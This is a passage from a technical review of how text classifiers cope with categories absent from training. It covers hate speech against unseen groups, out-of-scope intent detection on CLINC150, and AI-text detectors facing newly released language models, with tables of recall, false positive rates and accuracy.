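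The lists describe the posts, not what DistilBERT relied on. A simple classifier based only on which words occur showed similar trends across groups, though its F1 scores were at least 0.1 lower. The similar trends are indirect evidence that vocabulary matters.

The design also probably made group names unusually useful to a classifier. In the corpus on Muslims and Arabs, every hateful post targets that group, while a harmless post may mention no group. A classifier could label many posts correctly just by detecting mentions of the group, but this would work less well if it trained on several groups at once. The matched scores may also be too high because the researchers duplicated some scarce hateful posts. If they did this before splitting the data into training and test sets, as the order of their description suggests, copies of the same post ended up in both.

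### Leaving out two groups

Most real training sets cover several groups, and Chen and colleagues ran a test closer to that situation. Their system, GetFair, is meant to stop the classifier from using the group a post is about. A filter alters BERT's numerical summary of the post, and a second network predicts the group from the result. Training adjusts the filter to make those predictions fail while keeping the information the classifier needs to detect hate. To cover new groups, a third network generates the filter from the group's name, giving similar names similar filters. GetFair therefore needs a label for the group each post concerns, and in the experiments these labels came from the datasets' annotators.

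The researchers left out two groups at a time, in two datasets. They compared GetFair with five other methods for reducing bias, including FairReprogram, which adds learned signals to the input. The test sets contain almost equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, so recall and the false positive rate follow from accuracy A and F1:

r = F1 × (1 − A)/(1 − F1)

f = r − (2A − 1)

The table gives the estimates, adjusted for the exact class sizes. The first two rows come from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and the last two from Measuring Hate Speech, which covers YouTube, Twitter and Reddit.

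| Left out | In training | GetFair: recall | GetFair: false positive rate | FairReprogram: recall | FairReprogram: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim, white | male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Black, mental illness | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| female, Black | male, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, mental illness, Muslim, white | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| religion, sexuality | race, origin, age, gender, disability | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
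| age, disability | race, origin, gender, religion, sexuality | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.32 |

In the first row, GetFair and FairReprogram distinguish hateful posts from harmless ones about equally well. Their AUCs are 0.81 and 0.80, and the separation measure used above for debate topics is 1.27 for both. GetFair has the higher F1, 0.73 against 0.60, because FairReprogram is stricter, as the BiLSTM was on new topics. In the second row the separations are again close, at 1.53 for GetFair and 1.58 for FairReprogram. GetFair has a real but modest lead in the third row.

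Chen and colleagues mainly wanted error rates to be similar across groups, and GetFair did well by that standard. However, similar error rates are a poor guide to how well a method detects hate speech. LWBC, one of the other methods, had more similar error rates for Muslims and white people than FairReprogram did, but it flagged about 90% of hateful posts and 88% of harmless ones.

The researchers don't report scores for an ordinary BERT classifier or for classifiers trained on the same groups, so the results don't show how much worse the classifiers did because the groups were new. Test posts could also mention groups seen in training alongside the new ones, which may have made the posts easier to classify. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised GetFair's F1 on religion and sexuality from 0.66 to 0.79, so the choice of pretrained model clearly mattered.

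### Familiar insults aimed at new groups

Labelling the parts of a post separately might help if the problem is that certain insults always occur with certain groups. PLEAD, a dataset of 3,535 posts, has such labels. In "Artists are parasites", for example, "Artists" is labelled "target" and "are parasites" is labelled "dehumanising comparison". The post is not hateful under PLEAD's rules because artists are not a protected group. Ideally, a model trained on these labels would recognise "are parasites" as dehumanising whoever the target is.

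Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, found that this doesn't happen reliably. They first built U-PLEAD, a set of about 364,000 synthetic posts that recombine phrases from PLEAD. Each target occurs equally often with each hateful expression, and each expression occurs equally often in hateful and harmless posts. They used language models to turn the combinations into text, some of which reads oddly.

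The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, to mark threats. Trained on PLEAD, it had an F1 of 0.74 on PLEAD's test posts but only 0.57 on U-PLEAD, although its training data had included all the threats. Most of its errors were missed threats. For instance, it marked "should be shot" in a direct attack on lesbians but not in a post reporting what some people believe about Indigenous Australians. A second Gemma model trained on a similar number of U-PLEAD posts scored 0.76 on U-PLEAD and 0.73 on PLEAD. The unfamiliar style of the synthetic posts may explain part of the first model's drop, but the second model scored almost as well on PLEAD as on U-PLEAD, even though PLEAD's style was unfamiliar to it.

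For the full task, Calabrese and colleagues created eight tests of roughly 1,000 synthetic posts each. The new protected groups include Pacific Islanders, Mongolians, Ukrainians, pregnant people and veterans. Four tests cover attacks on a target, and four cover support for hateful organisations or events. The models had to choose between "not hateful" and four kinds of hate. The scores below are the percentages of posts that Gemma classified correctly. "Mixed" means that the researchers replaced 75% of the PLEAD training posts with U-PLEAD posts.

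| Test | Whole-post labels: PLEAD | Whole-post labels: mixed | Part labels: PLEAD | Part labels: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: new target, familiar attack | 50.6 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 60.1 |
| 2: familiar target, new attack | 56.4 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.7 |
| 3: familiar target and attack, rejected in new words | 59.4 | 70.6 | 75.8 | 63.2 |
| 4: new target, new attack | 50.6 | 52.5 | 55.4 | 57.4 |
| 1b: new organisation, familiar support | 24.0 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 30.9 |
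| 2b: familiar organisation, new support | 55.3 | 44.7 | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| 3b: familiar organisation and support, rejected in new words | 73.4 | 73.4 | 66.8 | 64.4 |
| 4b: new organisation, new support | 24.8 | 28.5 | 21.3 | 26.9 |

Tests 2 and 4 differ mainly in whether the target is new. When trained on PLEAD, Gemma scores 5 to 6 points lower on the new target, and Llama, a Meta model the researchers also tested, scores 5 to 8 points lower. DistilBERT's score dropped much more when it was trained on a single group. The researchers didn't train a model on the new groups as a control, so some of the loss could come from harder posts. Tests 1 and 4 suggest that new attacks make almost no difference when the target is also new. But these attacks were phrases from PLEAD that the researchers had kept out of U-PLEAD, so models trained on PLEAD may have seen them.

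Labelling the parts of a post made little difference on average. Across the eight tests, Gemma averaged 46.2 with whole-post labels and 46.9 with part labels, while Llama averaged 46.8 and 46.5. Part labels did help with new targets, raising Gemma's score by about 5 points and Llama's by 1 to 3 on tests 1 and 4, but they lowered Gemma's score on new organisations.

Adding recombined posts to the training data raised the average classification scores by about 3 points. It helped much more with identifying who is under attack and how, where Gemma's F1 across the eight tests rose from 0.23 to 0.45. Some of the remaining errors come from mislabeled test posts, since an expert who inspected 800 of the posts agreed with only 76% of the class labels.

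Tests 3 and 3b measure false alarms, since they contain only posts classed as harmless. The posts in test 3 repeat an attack on a familiar group to condemn it. With whole-post labels, Gemma wrongly flagged 41% of these posts after training on PLEAD and 29% after mixed training. With part labels, it wrongly flagged 24% after training on PLEAD and 37% after mixed training. The model had learned to mark harmful phrases in unfamiliar contexts, and a fixed rule then converted the marked phrases into a verdict, often without accounting for the writer's disapproval. Mixed training also reduced accuracy on ordinary PLEAD posts, by 12 points for whole-post classifiers and by less than 2 for those with part labels.

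### Hard test posts that new groups don't explain

In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) looked for the most difficult way to divide a dataset into training and test sets, then examined what made it difficult. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models, clustered posts by the models' internal representations, and moved the clusters furthest from the rest into the test set. Then they trained new models on the remaining posts.

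On a Reddit dataset, F1 on the hateful class fell from about 0.82 with a random split to mostly between 0 and 0.25. On HateXplain, a three-class dataset from Twitter and Gab, scores fell by around 36 points, to chance level or below. The HateXplain models still performed normally on randomly chosen held-out posts, so they had learned the task.

HateXplain's annotators had recorded the targeted groups, so the researchers could check whether unfamiliar groups explained the drop in performance. The number of groups under-represented in training correlated only weakly with the drop (0.21, not statistically significant). Vocabulary overlap between training and test posts correlated more strongly (−0.51), as did the number of rare words (0.44). Based on the squared correlations, vocabulary overlap accounts for about 26% of the variation in the drop and under-represented groups for about 4%.

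A hate speech classifier can therefore fail badly for reasons that have little to do with new groups. The result is weaker evidence about what happens when a group really is new, because the researchers did not set out to remove whole groups from the training data. Vocabulary and groups are also hard to separate, since names, slurs and stereotypes are part of the vocabulary. In the splits that the researchers plotted, the test posts lay between the hateful and harmless ones, so many of them may have been hard to classify whatever the training data. A comparison with randomly chosen test posts cannot show whether they were.

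### Larger models and unseen datasets

Two 2026 studies tested larger models, but both held out datasets, not groups. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on four others. It also tested a checklist, in which an instruction-tuned model (one trained to follow written requests) answers ten yes/no questions about a post. The questions include whether the post targets people for a protected characteristic, whether it dehumanises them, and whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it. A small decision tree, trained on the labelled dataset, combines the answers. The table gives AUC on the training dataset's test posts, followed by the average AUC on the other four datasets.

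| Training dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | Gemma 12B, fine-tuned | Mistral 24B, fine-tuned | Mistral 24B, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 / 0.742 | 0.914 / 0.896 | 0.912 / 0.910 | 0.842 / 0.897 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 / 0.688 | 0.928 / 0.861 | 0.924 / 0.658 | 0.830 / 0.901 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 / 0.665 | 0.937 / 0.872 | 0.934 / 0.809 | 0.934 / 0.863 |

BERT's AUC falls by 13 to 18 points on unseen datasets and Gemma's by only 2 to 7. Larger models therefore narrow this gap, though not always, as Mistral's collapse after training on HateXplain shows. Instruction tuning can't be the reason for the improvement, because Girón and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the models without it. The checklist, which uses instruction-tuned models, held up better than fine-tuning for five of the eight larger models trained on HateXplain and three of the eight trained on Stormfront,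 a dataset from a white supremacist forum. With Measuring Hate Speech, the largest and most varied training set, fine-tuning was better for all eight.

These scores don't measure recall or false alarms at a particular threshold. The groups were also not necessarily new, because Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain both supplied hateful posts for all ten groups that Yoder and colleagues studied.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, fine-tuned an instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They trained it on 36 English datasets combined, each with a prompt stating its question, and trained further models with one dataset left out. Over 17 tasks, the average score was 50.4 without fine-tuning, 56.4 when the test dataset was left out of training and 70.3 when it was included.

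Much of that 14-point loss comes from tasks that go beyond detecting hate, such as sorting sexist posts into subtypes or rewriting toxic sentences. Five datasets have a main yes/no question, and on those questions the averages are 67.4, 73.2 and 78.2, so the loss is the 5 points between the last two. Differing definitions probably contribute too. On three tasks about whether a post has a target, training on the other datasets made the model worse than no fine-tuning at all, and Edman and colleagues suspect that differing definitions are the reason. The groups again remained in the training data. When a dataset on misogyny was left out, for example, the model still trained on another about hatred of women and immigrants.

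Large models also detect hate speech against some groups better than others. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on hate speech written by language models. Recall was 85% for attacks based on religion and 73% for those based on sexuality, and precision was 95% and 84%, respectively. None of these groups was deliberately held out, so gaps this large can arise even when no group is new to the model.

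Zhang and colleagues also generated training posts about 34 groups. When classifiers were poor at detecting hate speech against a group, training them on posts about all 34 groups worked better than training them on posts about that group alone. Posts about other groups therefore helped, as examples from other debates helped with cloning and the death penalty.

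## Recognising a request whose label did not exist in training

Intent classifiers sort users' requests to a chatbot or voice assistant into a fixed list of categories, called intents, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. They have no correct label for a request outside the list, whereas a hate speech classifier's labels still apply to posts about a group missing from its training data.

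Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on 75 intents and tested it on those and 75 others. It scored 96.8% on the intents it was trained on and exactly 0% on the others. A model that takes its labels as text can do better. One such model in *Improving Generalization in Intent Detection* (2025) scored between 43% and 91% on intents left out of training. A classifier without this ability can at best reject requests whose intents were not in its training data.

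### Why a classifier can be confident about an unknown request

Suppose a bank's chatbot knows three intents. Softmax turns the three scores for a request, z, into probabilities as follows:

p(intent i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3))

| Request | Balance | Transfer | Lost card | Probability of "balance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How much is in my savings account?" | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.94 |
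| "How are my sports teams doing?" | 1 | −2 | −3 | 0.94 |

The second request matches all three intents poorly, but "balance" leads by the same margin as in the first. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "balance" gets the same probability for both requests. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the highest can never fall below a third.

Training does nothing to prevent high confidence on unknown requests. Every training request belongs to one of the three intents, and the loss falls as the correct intent's score rises relative to the others, so no example rewards low confidence. In practice, classifiers tend to be less confident about unknown requests, but softmax doesn't guarantee this.

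### 150 intents and everything else

The usual test for this problem is CLINC150, a dataset that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019). They paid crowd workers to write requests for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

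The dataset also contains 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "create a contact labeled mom", that fit none of the intents. Some were failed attempts at writing a request for a known intent, and others came from prompts about different topics. They resemble the known requests in style, so a classifier can't easily pick them out that way.

With one common rejection method, BERT classified 96.9% of requests with known intents correctly but rejected only 40.3% of out-of-scope requests. The system that rejected the most out-of-scope requests caught 66% of them, but it classified only 90.9% of requests with known intents correctly.

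### A confidence threshold

The simplest remedy is to reject requests whose highest predicted probability is below a threshold, which requires no out-of-scope training examples. In tests by Larson and colleagues, BERT with a threshold rejected 52.3% of out-of-scope requests and classified 96.2% of known ones correctly. It either rejected the remaining 3.8% of known requests or assigned them the wrong intent.

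That recall partly reflects how the researchers chose the threshold. They took the value with the highest validation score, treating "out of scope" as one more intent. Only 100 of the 3,100 validation requests were out of scope, so a threshold could miss many of them and still get the highest score.

A stricter threshold catches far more out-of-scope requests. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on the known intents of CLINC150 and set the threshold so that it rejected 95% of out-of-scope requests. At that threshold, the model also wrongly rejected 11.6% of known requests. With these error rates, if 5% of a chatbot's traffic were out of scope, only about 30% of its rejections would be correct.

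They found that threshold using the out-of-scope test requests, which a developer wouldn't have. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead start from the share ε of known requests that the developer is willing to wrongly reject. They score a separate set of M known requests and set the threshold so that it would reject a share ε of them. If future known requests are of the same kind, the chance of wrongly rejecting one is at most ε + 1/(M + 1). With 1,000 requests and an ε of 5%, that limit is 5.1%. The method limits wrong rejections but doesn't guarantee any particular recall on out-of-scope requests, which depends on what users ask.

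### A "none of these" class

A developer can also collect out-of-scope requests and train the classifier to give them their own label. BERT's recall of 40.3% came from training this way with 100 out-of-scope examples. With 250 examples, recall rose to 59.2%, while accuracy on known requests fell slightly, from 96.9% to 96.7%.

This remedy causes few errors on known requests, but it generalises poorly. Out-of-scope requests have nothing in common except that they fit no intent, and Larson and colleagues split them so that requests written for the same prompt never appeared in both training and test data. Adding many easy examples didn't help either. When the researchers added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as out-of-scope examples to a two-stage version, in which BERT first decided whether a request was in scope, recall was 40.4%.

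Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, create harder out-of-scope examples artificially. They mix the numerical representations of two requests with different intents in random proportions and label the result out of scope. They combine these examples with unrelated questions and a threshold set on known requests alone. They report F1 scores on unknown requests 8 to 20% higher than those of recent methods, although they train only a small network on top of frozen language models.

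### Distance from the known intents

The third remedy uses the classifier's internal representation of a request, h, instead of its probabilities. Podolskiy and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the known intents. They then average the representations of each intent's training requests to get a centre, μ, and calculate a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how requests vary around their centres. A new request's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

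d = min over intents c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The covariance matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where known requests hardly vary. If the distance d exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the request. Unlike softmax, d can show that a request is far from every intent, even when one is clearly the nearest.

When set to catch 95% of unknown requests in CLINC150, the distance method wrongly rejected 6.8% of known requests, compared with 11.6% for softmax. Fine-tuning seems essential to this result, because it gathered requests with the same intent into tight clusters and left the centres of different intents almost at right angles. When Li and colleagues applied the distance method to a Llama model that they had not fine-tuned, it wrongly rejected 75% of known requests at the same recall in one test on part of CLINC150 and 96% in another. The tests differ in other ways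 too, but training on known intents evidently doesn't have to make a model worse at noticing unknown ones.

The remaining errors are mostly requests close to a known intent. The RoBERTa system classified "read my friend's text message" as a request to send a text, and "how old is Jennifer Anniston?" as a question about the chatbot's own age. The second error looks like a category-specific shortcut. If only one known intent involves asking how old somebody is, the classifier can identify it from the words "how old" without learning who the question is about. Some other errors came from labelling mistakes in the dataset, which marks "give me the weather forecast for today" as out of scope even though weather is one of the intents.

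With few training examples, every method wrongly rejects more known requests in order to catch out-of-scope ones. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples per intent. When it rejected 95% of out-of-scope requests, it also rejected 25% of known ones with softmax and 22% with an improved distance method. With ten examples per intent, those figures fell to 20% and 18%.

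They also found that detection gets worse as the list of known intents grows. Going from 3 intents to 20 cut the smallest distance between an out-of-scope request and the centre of a known intent by 20%, because a longer list leaves less empty space between intents. In hate speech detection, adding posts about more groups helped the classifier with groups it detected poorly, but here each added intent is another label that an unknown request can be mistaken for.

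### Fine-tuned and prompted models in 2025 and 2026

Accuracy on the known intents of CLINC150 has little room left to improve. *DeepOpen* (Song, Naseem and Yuan, 2026) reached 98.0% by combining four fine-tuned models, in a test without out-of-scope requests.

Models have improved less at rejecting out-of-scope requests, at least with the standard method. Rodrigues and Vas fine-tuned RoBERTa with 250 out-of-scope examples in an extra class, and its out-of-scope recall was 58.1%, about the same as BERT's in 2019. They also gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and allowed it to answer "out of scope", but gave it no training examples. Its out-of-scope recall was 85.6%, but it classified only 89.2% of known requests correctly, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa.

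Rodrigues and Vas conclude that the prompted model, Claude, is far better at abstaining than RoBERTa, and they attribute this to its knowledge of the world. Their F1 and recall scores suggest another explanation, which is that Claude rejects requests more readily overall. Together, the scores imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11 of the 4,500 known requests and Claude about 158. The table also includes the two RoBERTa systems of Podolskiy and colleagues, and its last column gives the separation measure used above for debate topics.

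| System | Out-of-scope requests rejected | Known requests wrongly rejected | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, extra class | 58.1% | 0.2% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 85.6% | 3.5% | 2.9 |
| RoBERTa, softmax threshold | 95% | 11.6% | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa, distance | 95% | 6.8% | 3.1 |

All four systems separate known from unknown requests about equally well and differ mainly in how readily they reject requests. If RoBERTa with the extra class had rejected as many known requests as Claude did, its recall would have been roughly 89%. That estimate assumes normally distributed scores and is based on very few wrong rejections, but the results of Podolskiy and colleagues support it. Claude's performance is still impressive because it had no labelled requests.

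Prompted models also vary in how often they reject. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four of them on the text of scanned documents that belonged to none of 16 listed categories. Depending on the prompt, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen 3 32B rejected between 37% and 64% of the documents, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral 7B rejected between 3% and 20%. Without figures for how often each model wrongly rejects documents that do belong to a listed category, these rates can't show which model best separates those documents from the rest. Long lists may be a problem for prompted models too. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), shortening the list of intents improved out-of-scope detection on one of two datasets.

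Requests from real users are harder to classify than those written by crowd workers. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) used 6,492 requests that users had sent to a working dialogue system with 42 intents. A small classifier proposed three intents, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters either picked one or answered "out of scope". To fine-tune Llama without real out-of-scope examples, the researchers took requests with known intents and paired each with three wrong intents, so that "out of scope" was the right answer.

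Fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.40 to 0.70, while precision stayed at 0.51. About half of the rejected requests were therefore ones the system should have handled. Accuracy on known intents rose from 0.77 to 0.86 on this dataset but fell by up to 0.06 on three public ones.

### When the label exists but its score is too low

Sometimes a model has an output for a category, but the fine-tuning data contain no examples of it. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, studied this with images, not text. They took a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in photographs and fine-tuned it on artistic renditions or sketches of half the classes used in each test, then tested it on renditions or sketches of all those classes. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

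| Version | Classes in fine-tuning | Absent classes |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 81.3 | 3.5 |
| After fine-tuning, smaller constant added | 80.3 | 30.5 |
| After fine-tuning, larger constant added | 60.1 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 |

The fall from 23.8% to 3.5% looks as if the network had forgotten the absent classes. To find out, the researchers split the probability of an absent class into two factors:

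p(class) = p(any absent class) × p(class, given that it is an absent one)

The second factor did not decline. When the network had to choose only among absent classes, it did slightly better than before fine-tuning. Its features also improved. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average representation gave 50.5% accuracy on absent classes, up from 32.5%. Only the first factor fell sharply, so the network almost always chose a class from the fine-tuning data.

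Fine-tuning lowers the scores of all classes absent from its data by similar amounts, because none of them is the correct answer in any fine-tuning example. Suppose a sketch of a truck initially scores 7 for "truck", 4 for "bus" and 5 for "dog". If fine-tuning on animals lowers both vehicle scores by 4, "dog" now scores highest, with 5 to 3 for "truck". Adding 4 to the score of every absent class restores the right answer.

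The same constant also raises the vehicle scores of real dogs, so the larger constant in the table lowers accuracy on the fine-tuned classes by 21 points. Mai and colleagues set both constants without any images of absent classes. They based the smaller one on the average gap between scores in the fine-tuning data. For the larger one, they treated some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and looked for the value that balanced the two groups. But on a set of eight other image datasets, the second method reduced overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%.

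The benefits were smaller when fine-tuning covered few classes. They also depended on careful settings with optimisers such as Adam, the family Talur and colleagues used for RoBERTa. The network had learned the absent classes before fine-tuning, whereas a new intent has no score that a developer could add a constant to.

*Learn or Recall?* (2023) reports the closest test on text. Zheng, Qiu and Ma divided CLINC150 into 15 groups of intents and trained language models on one group after another, without going back to earlier ones. Accuracy on all the intents learned so far fell from about 98% to 10%. They then froze the models and trained a new classification layer on labelled examples of every intent, and accuracy was high again. As with the images, the representations had stayed usable, while the original layer gave recent intents much higher scores than older ones.

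The parallel is incomplete because the models had trained on the older intents before moving on, and Zheng and colleagues didn't try adding a constant. They found that the old intents' weights had shifted relative to the representations, which a single constant might not repair. The new layer was also an easy test, since even models that started with random weights instead of pretrained ones did well on it after the same training.

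## Detecting AI-written text from an unseen language model

Teachers, journals and websites use detectors to check whether a language model wrote a text. Developers often build these detectors by fine-tuning a classifier on human texts and AI-written counterparts. The categories here are the language models that wrote the AI texts, and companies release new models every few months. Unlike a request with a new intent, text from a new model still fits one of the detector's existing labels, "AI-written", so the detector could classify it correctly.

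A new language model mainly affects a detector's recall. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) points out that misses depend on the model that wrote the AI texts, while false positives depend on the human texts the detector receives.

The label in this task refers to a text's origin, and style is often the only evidence of origin in the text. A detector can therefore reasonably rely on surface cues such as word choice, but this is a shortcut if the words are typical of only some models.

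### Near-perfect recall on some unseen models

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe a commercial detector made by their company, Pangram Labs. For each human text in the training data, a language model wrote a counterpart on the same topic and of similar length, so that the detector couldn't rely on topic or length to tell them apart. After training the detector, the researchers searched millions of human documents for false positives, added some of these, with new AI counterparts, to the training data, and retrained it.

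The detector was tested on 1,300 texts from each of seven open models absent from its training data. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, recall was between 99.61% and 100%.

Emi and Spero don't list the models that supplied the training texts, so it is hard to judge how much the seven models differed from them. Two of the seven, Vicuna 1.5 and MythoMax, are modified versions of Meta's Llama 2. If Pangram's training data included text from Llama 2, it had already learned from a model closely related to both.

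Academic detectors have also done well on unseen models. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) reports 100% recall on text from Anthropic's Claude, which was not in the detector's training data, though the detector also flagged 3.07% of human texts. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers had an AUC of 0.976 to 0.993 on answers from five other models. Performance fell more when the questions came from a new source. On one such source, a DeBERTa detector's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61, close to guessing.

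### Sudden failures on new generations

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested detectors on models in the order of their release. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on different selections of these rewrites. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of human-written abstracts.

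A control detector, trained on the same model version it had to detect, had a median recall of 99.9%. Detectors trained only on earlier versions from the same company had recall above 85% for 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors, with a median of 95.4%. Recall fell to 26.6% on GPT-5 and to 3.8% on Muse-Glimmer, the first open model in Meta's Muse family.

Strictness caused most of the BiLSTM's lost recall on unseen debate topics, but it can't explain the loss here because the false positive rate was the same in both conditions. Allowing 5% false positives raised recall to 57.9% on GPT-5 but only to 14.0% on Muse-Glimmer. The separation measure used above is about 4.3 for a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer and 0.6 for one trained on Meta's earlier models. If Muse-Glimmer had written 20% of the abstracts submitted to a journal, the first detector's precision would be 96% and the second's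 would be 49%.

A detector can still miss many rewrites from a version included in its training data. One trained on all 23 versions missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, whereas one trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed only 2.6%. Training on all the available rewrites, rather than a few from each version, didn't help. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts.

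### Independent tests of Pangram

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2. It flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The share of AI rewrites it labelled as fully human-written ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Pangram released this version in May 2026 and Muse-Glimmer appeared in August, so the detector almost certainly hadn't trained on Muse-Glimmer's text.

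Pangram missed about a third of all the rewrites, including many from older models, and its miss rate had no significant relationship with release date. The models' newness therefore can't fully explain the misses. Rewritten abstracts may be harder to detect than the texts in the company's own tests.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) reports a failure that looks more like a result of the model being new. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Pangram identified only 34% of the model's abstracts as fully or partly AI-written, although it was near-perfect on older models. Its recall improved greatly after the May update. Pangram itself reported 99.5% recall on GPT-5.4 at the model's release, and Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in text length, prompts or data could explain the disagreement.

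In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, detected every text from three recent models and flagged none of 200 human texts. With so few human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Together, the tests support Pangram's claim of very few false positives much better than they support any general claim about its recall on new models.

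### How different a new model is

Two models can write alike or very differently, whether or not they come from the same company. The table shows some of Nakajima and Mizuno's results, all at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Same company? | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | Llama 3.3 | no | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Llama 4 Maverick | yes | 99.2% |
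| Qwen2.5 | Qwen3.8 | yes | 86% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-5.4 | yes | 0.2% |
| Any one of three GPT-5.6 versions | GPT-4 | yes | at most 0.2% |

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how often each version used each word. They measured the distance between two versions' word frequencies, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

and D(P‖M) is the sum over all words w of P(w) × log₂(P(w)/M(w)). The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the versions have no words in common.

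Across the 253 pairs of versions, the rank correlation between this distance and recall was −0.85, and it was −0.80 after the researchers adjusted for company, release date and text length. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer were also the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessors.

A simple detector based only on word frequencies failed at the same two points. Its median recall was 92.9% when trained on the version it was tested on, but after training on earlier versions it caught only 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Word frequencies alone can therefore produce both the high recall and the sharp drops, although RoBERTa may also have used other cues.

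Tests in Kazakh also suggest that detectors work better when the unseen model is similar to those in the training data. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), detectors trained without one of the four training models still had a recall of at least 94.4%, but detectors had trouble with models built specifically for Kazakh. Ren and colleagues likewise found that detectors transferred better within Google's Gemini family than between less similar models.

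Leave-one-model-out tests can be too easy. If the training data contain text from models that write like the one left out, the test shows little about how the detector will handle the next generation of models. Models can also differ in formatting. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested detectors for mathematical papers on four left-out models. The detectors still worked well, but the researchers suspect that the one reading the papers' source code relied partly on how each model marks up formulas, which would be a category-specific shortcut.

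### Grammar, vocabulary and failure

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) looked for linguistic features that could explain why detectors fail. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: scientific abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to questions. Seven models wrote counterparts to them: Llama 3.3, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral Large, Solar Pro and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1 output.

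Each model wrote every counterpart using six kinds of prompt. The simplest gave basic information such as a title and a length. The others added three human examples, asked the model to imitate the style of a human example, told it to think step by step, supplied worked instructions, or had it criticise and revise its own draft. The researchers removed obvious giveaways, such as "Certainly!" and bullet points, from the resulting 504,000 texts.

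They fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa detectors on each combination of prompt, model and domain, then changed one of the three at a time. Accuracy was usually close to 100% when nothing changed. The results for each kind of change were as follows:

- **New domain:** This caused the largest drop. Detectors trained on abstracts had an accuracy as low as 57% on news.
- **New prompt:** Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% in transfers to or from the prompt with three examples. Other changes of prompt had little effect.
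- **New model:** Detectors trained on Qwen or Solar did poorly on Llama's texts, while transfer between other models was more stable. The drop was smaller than for new domains.

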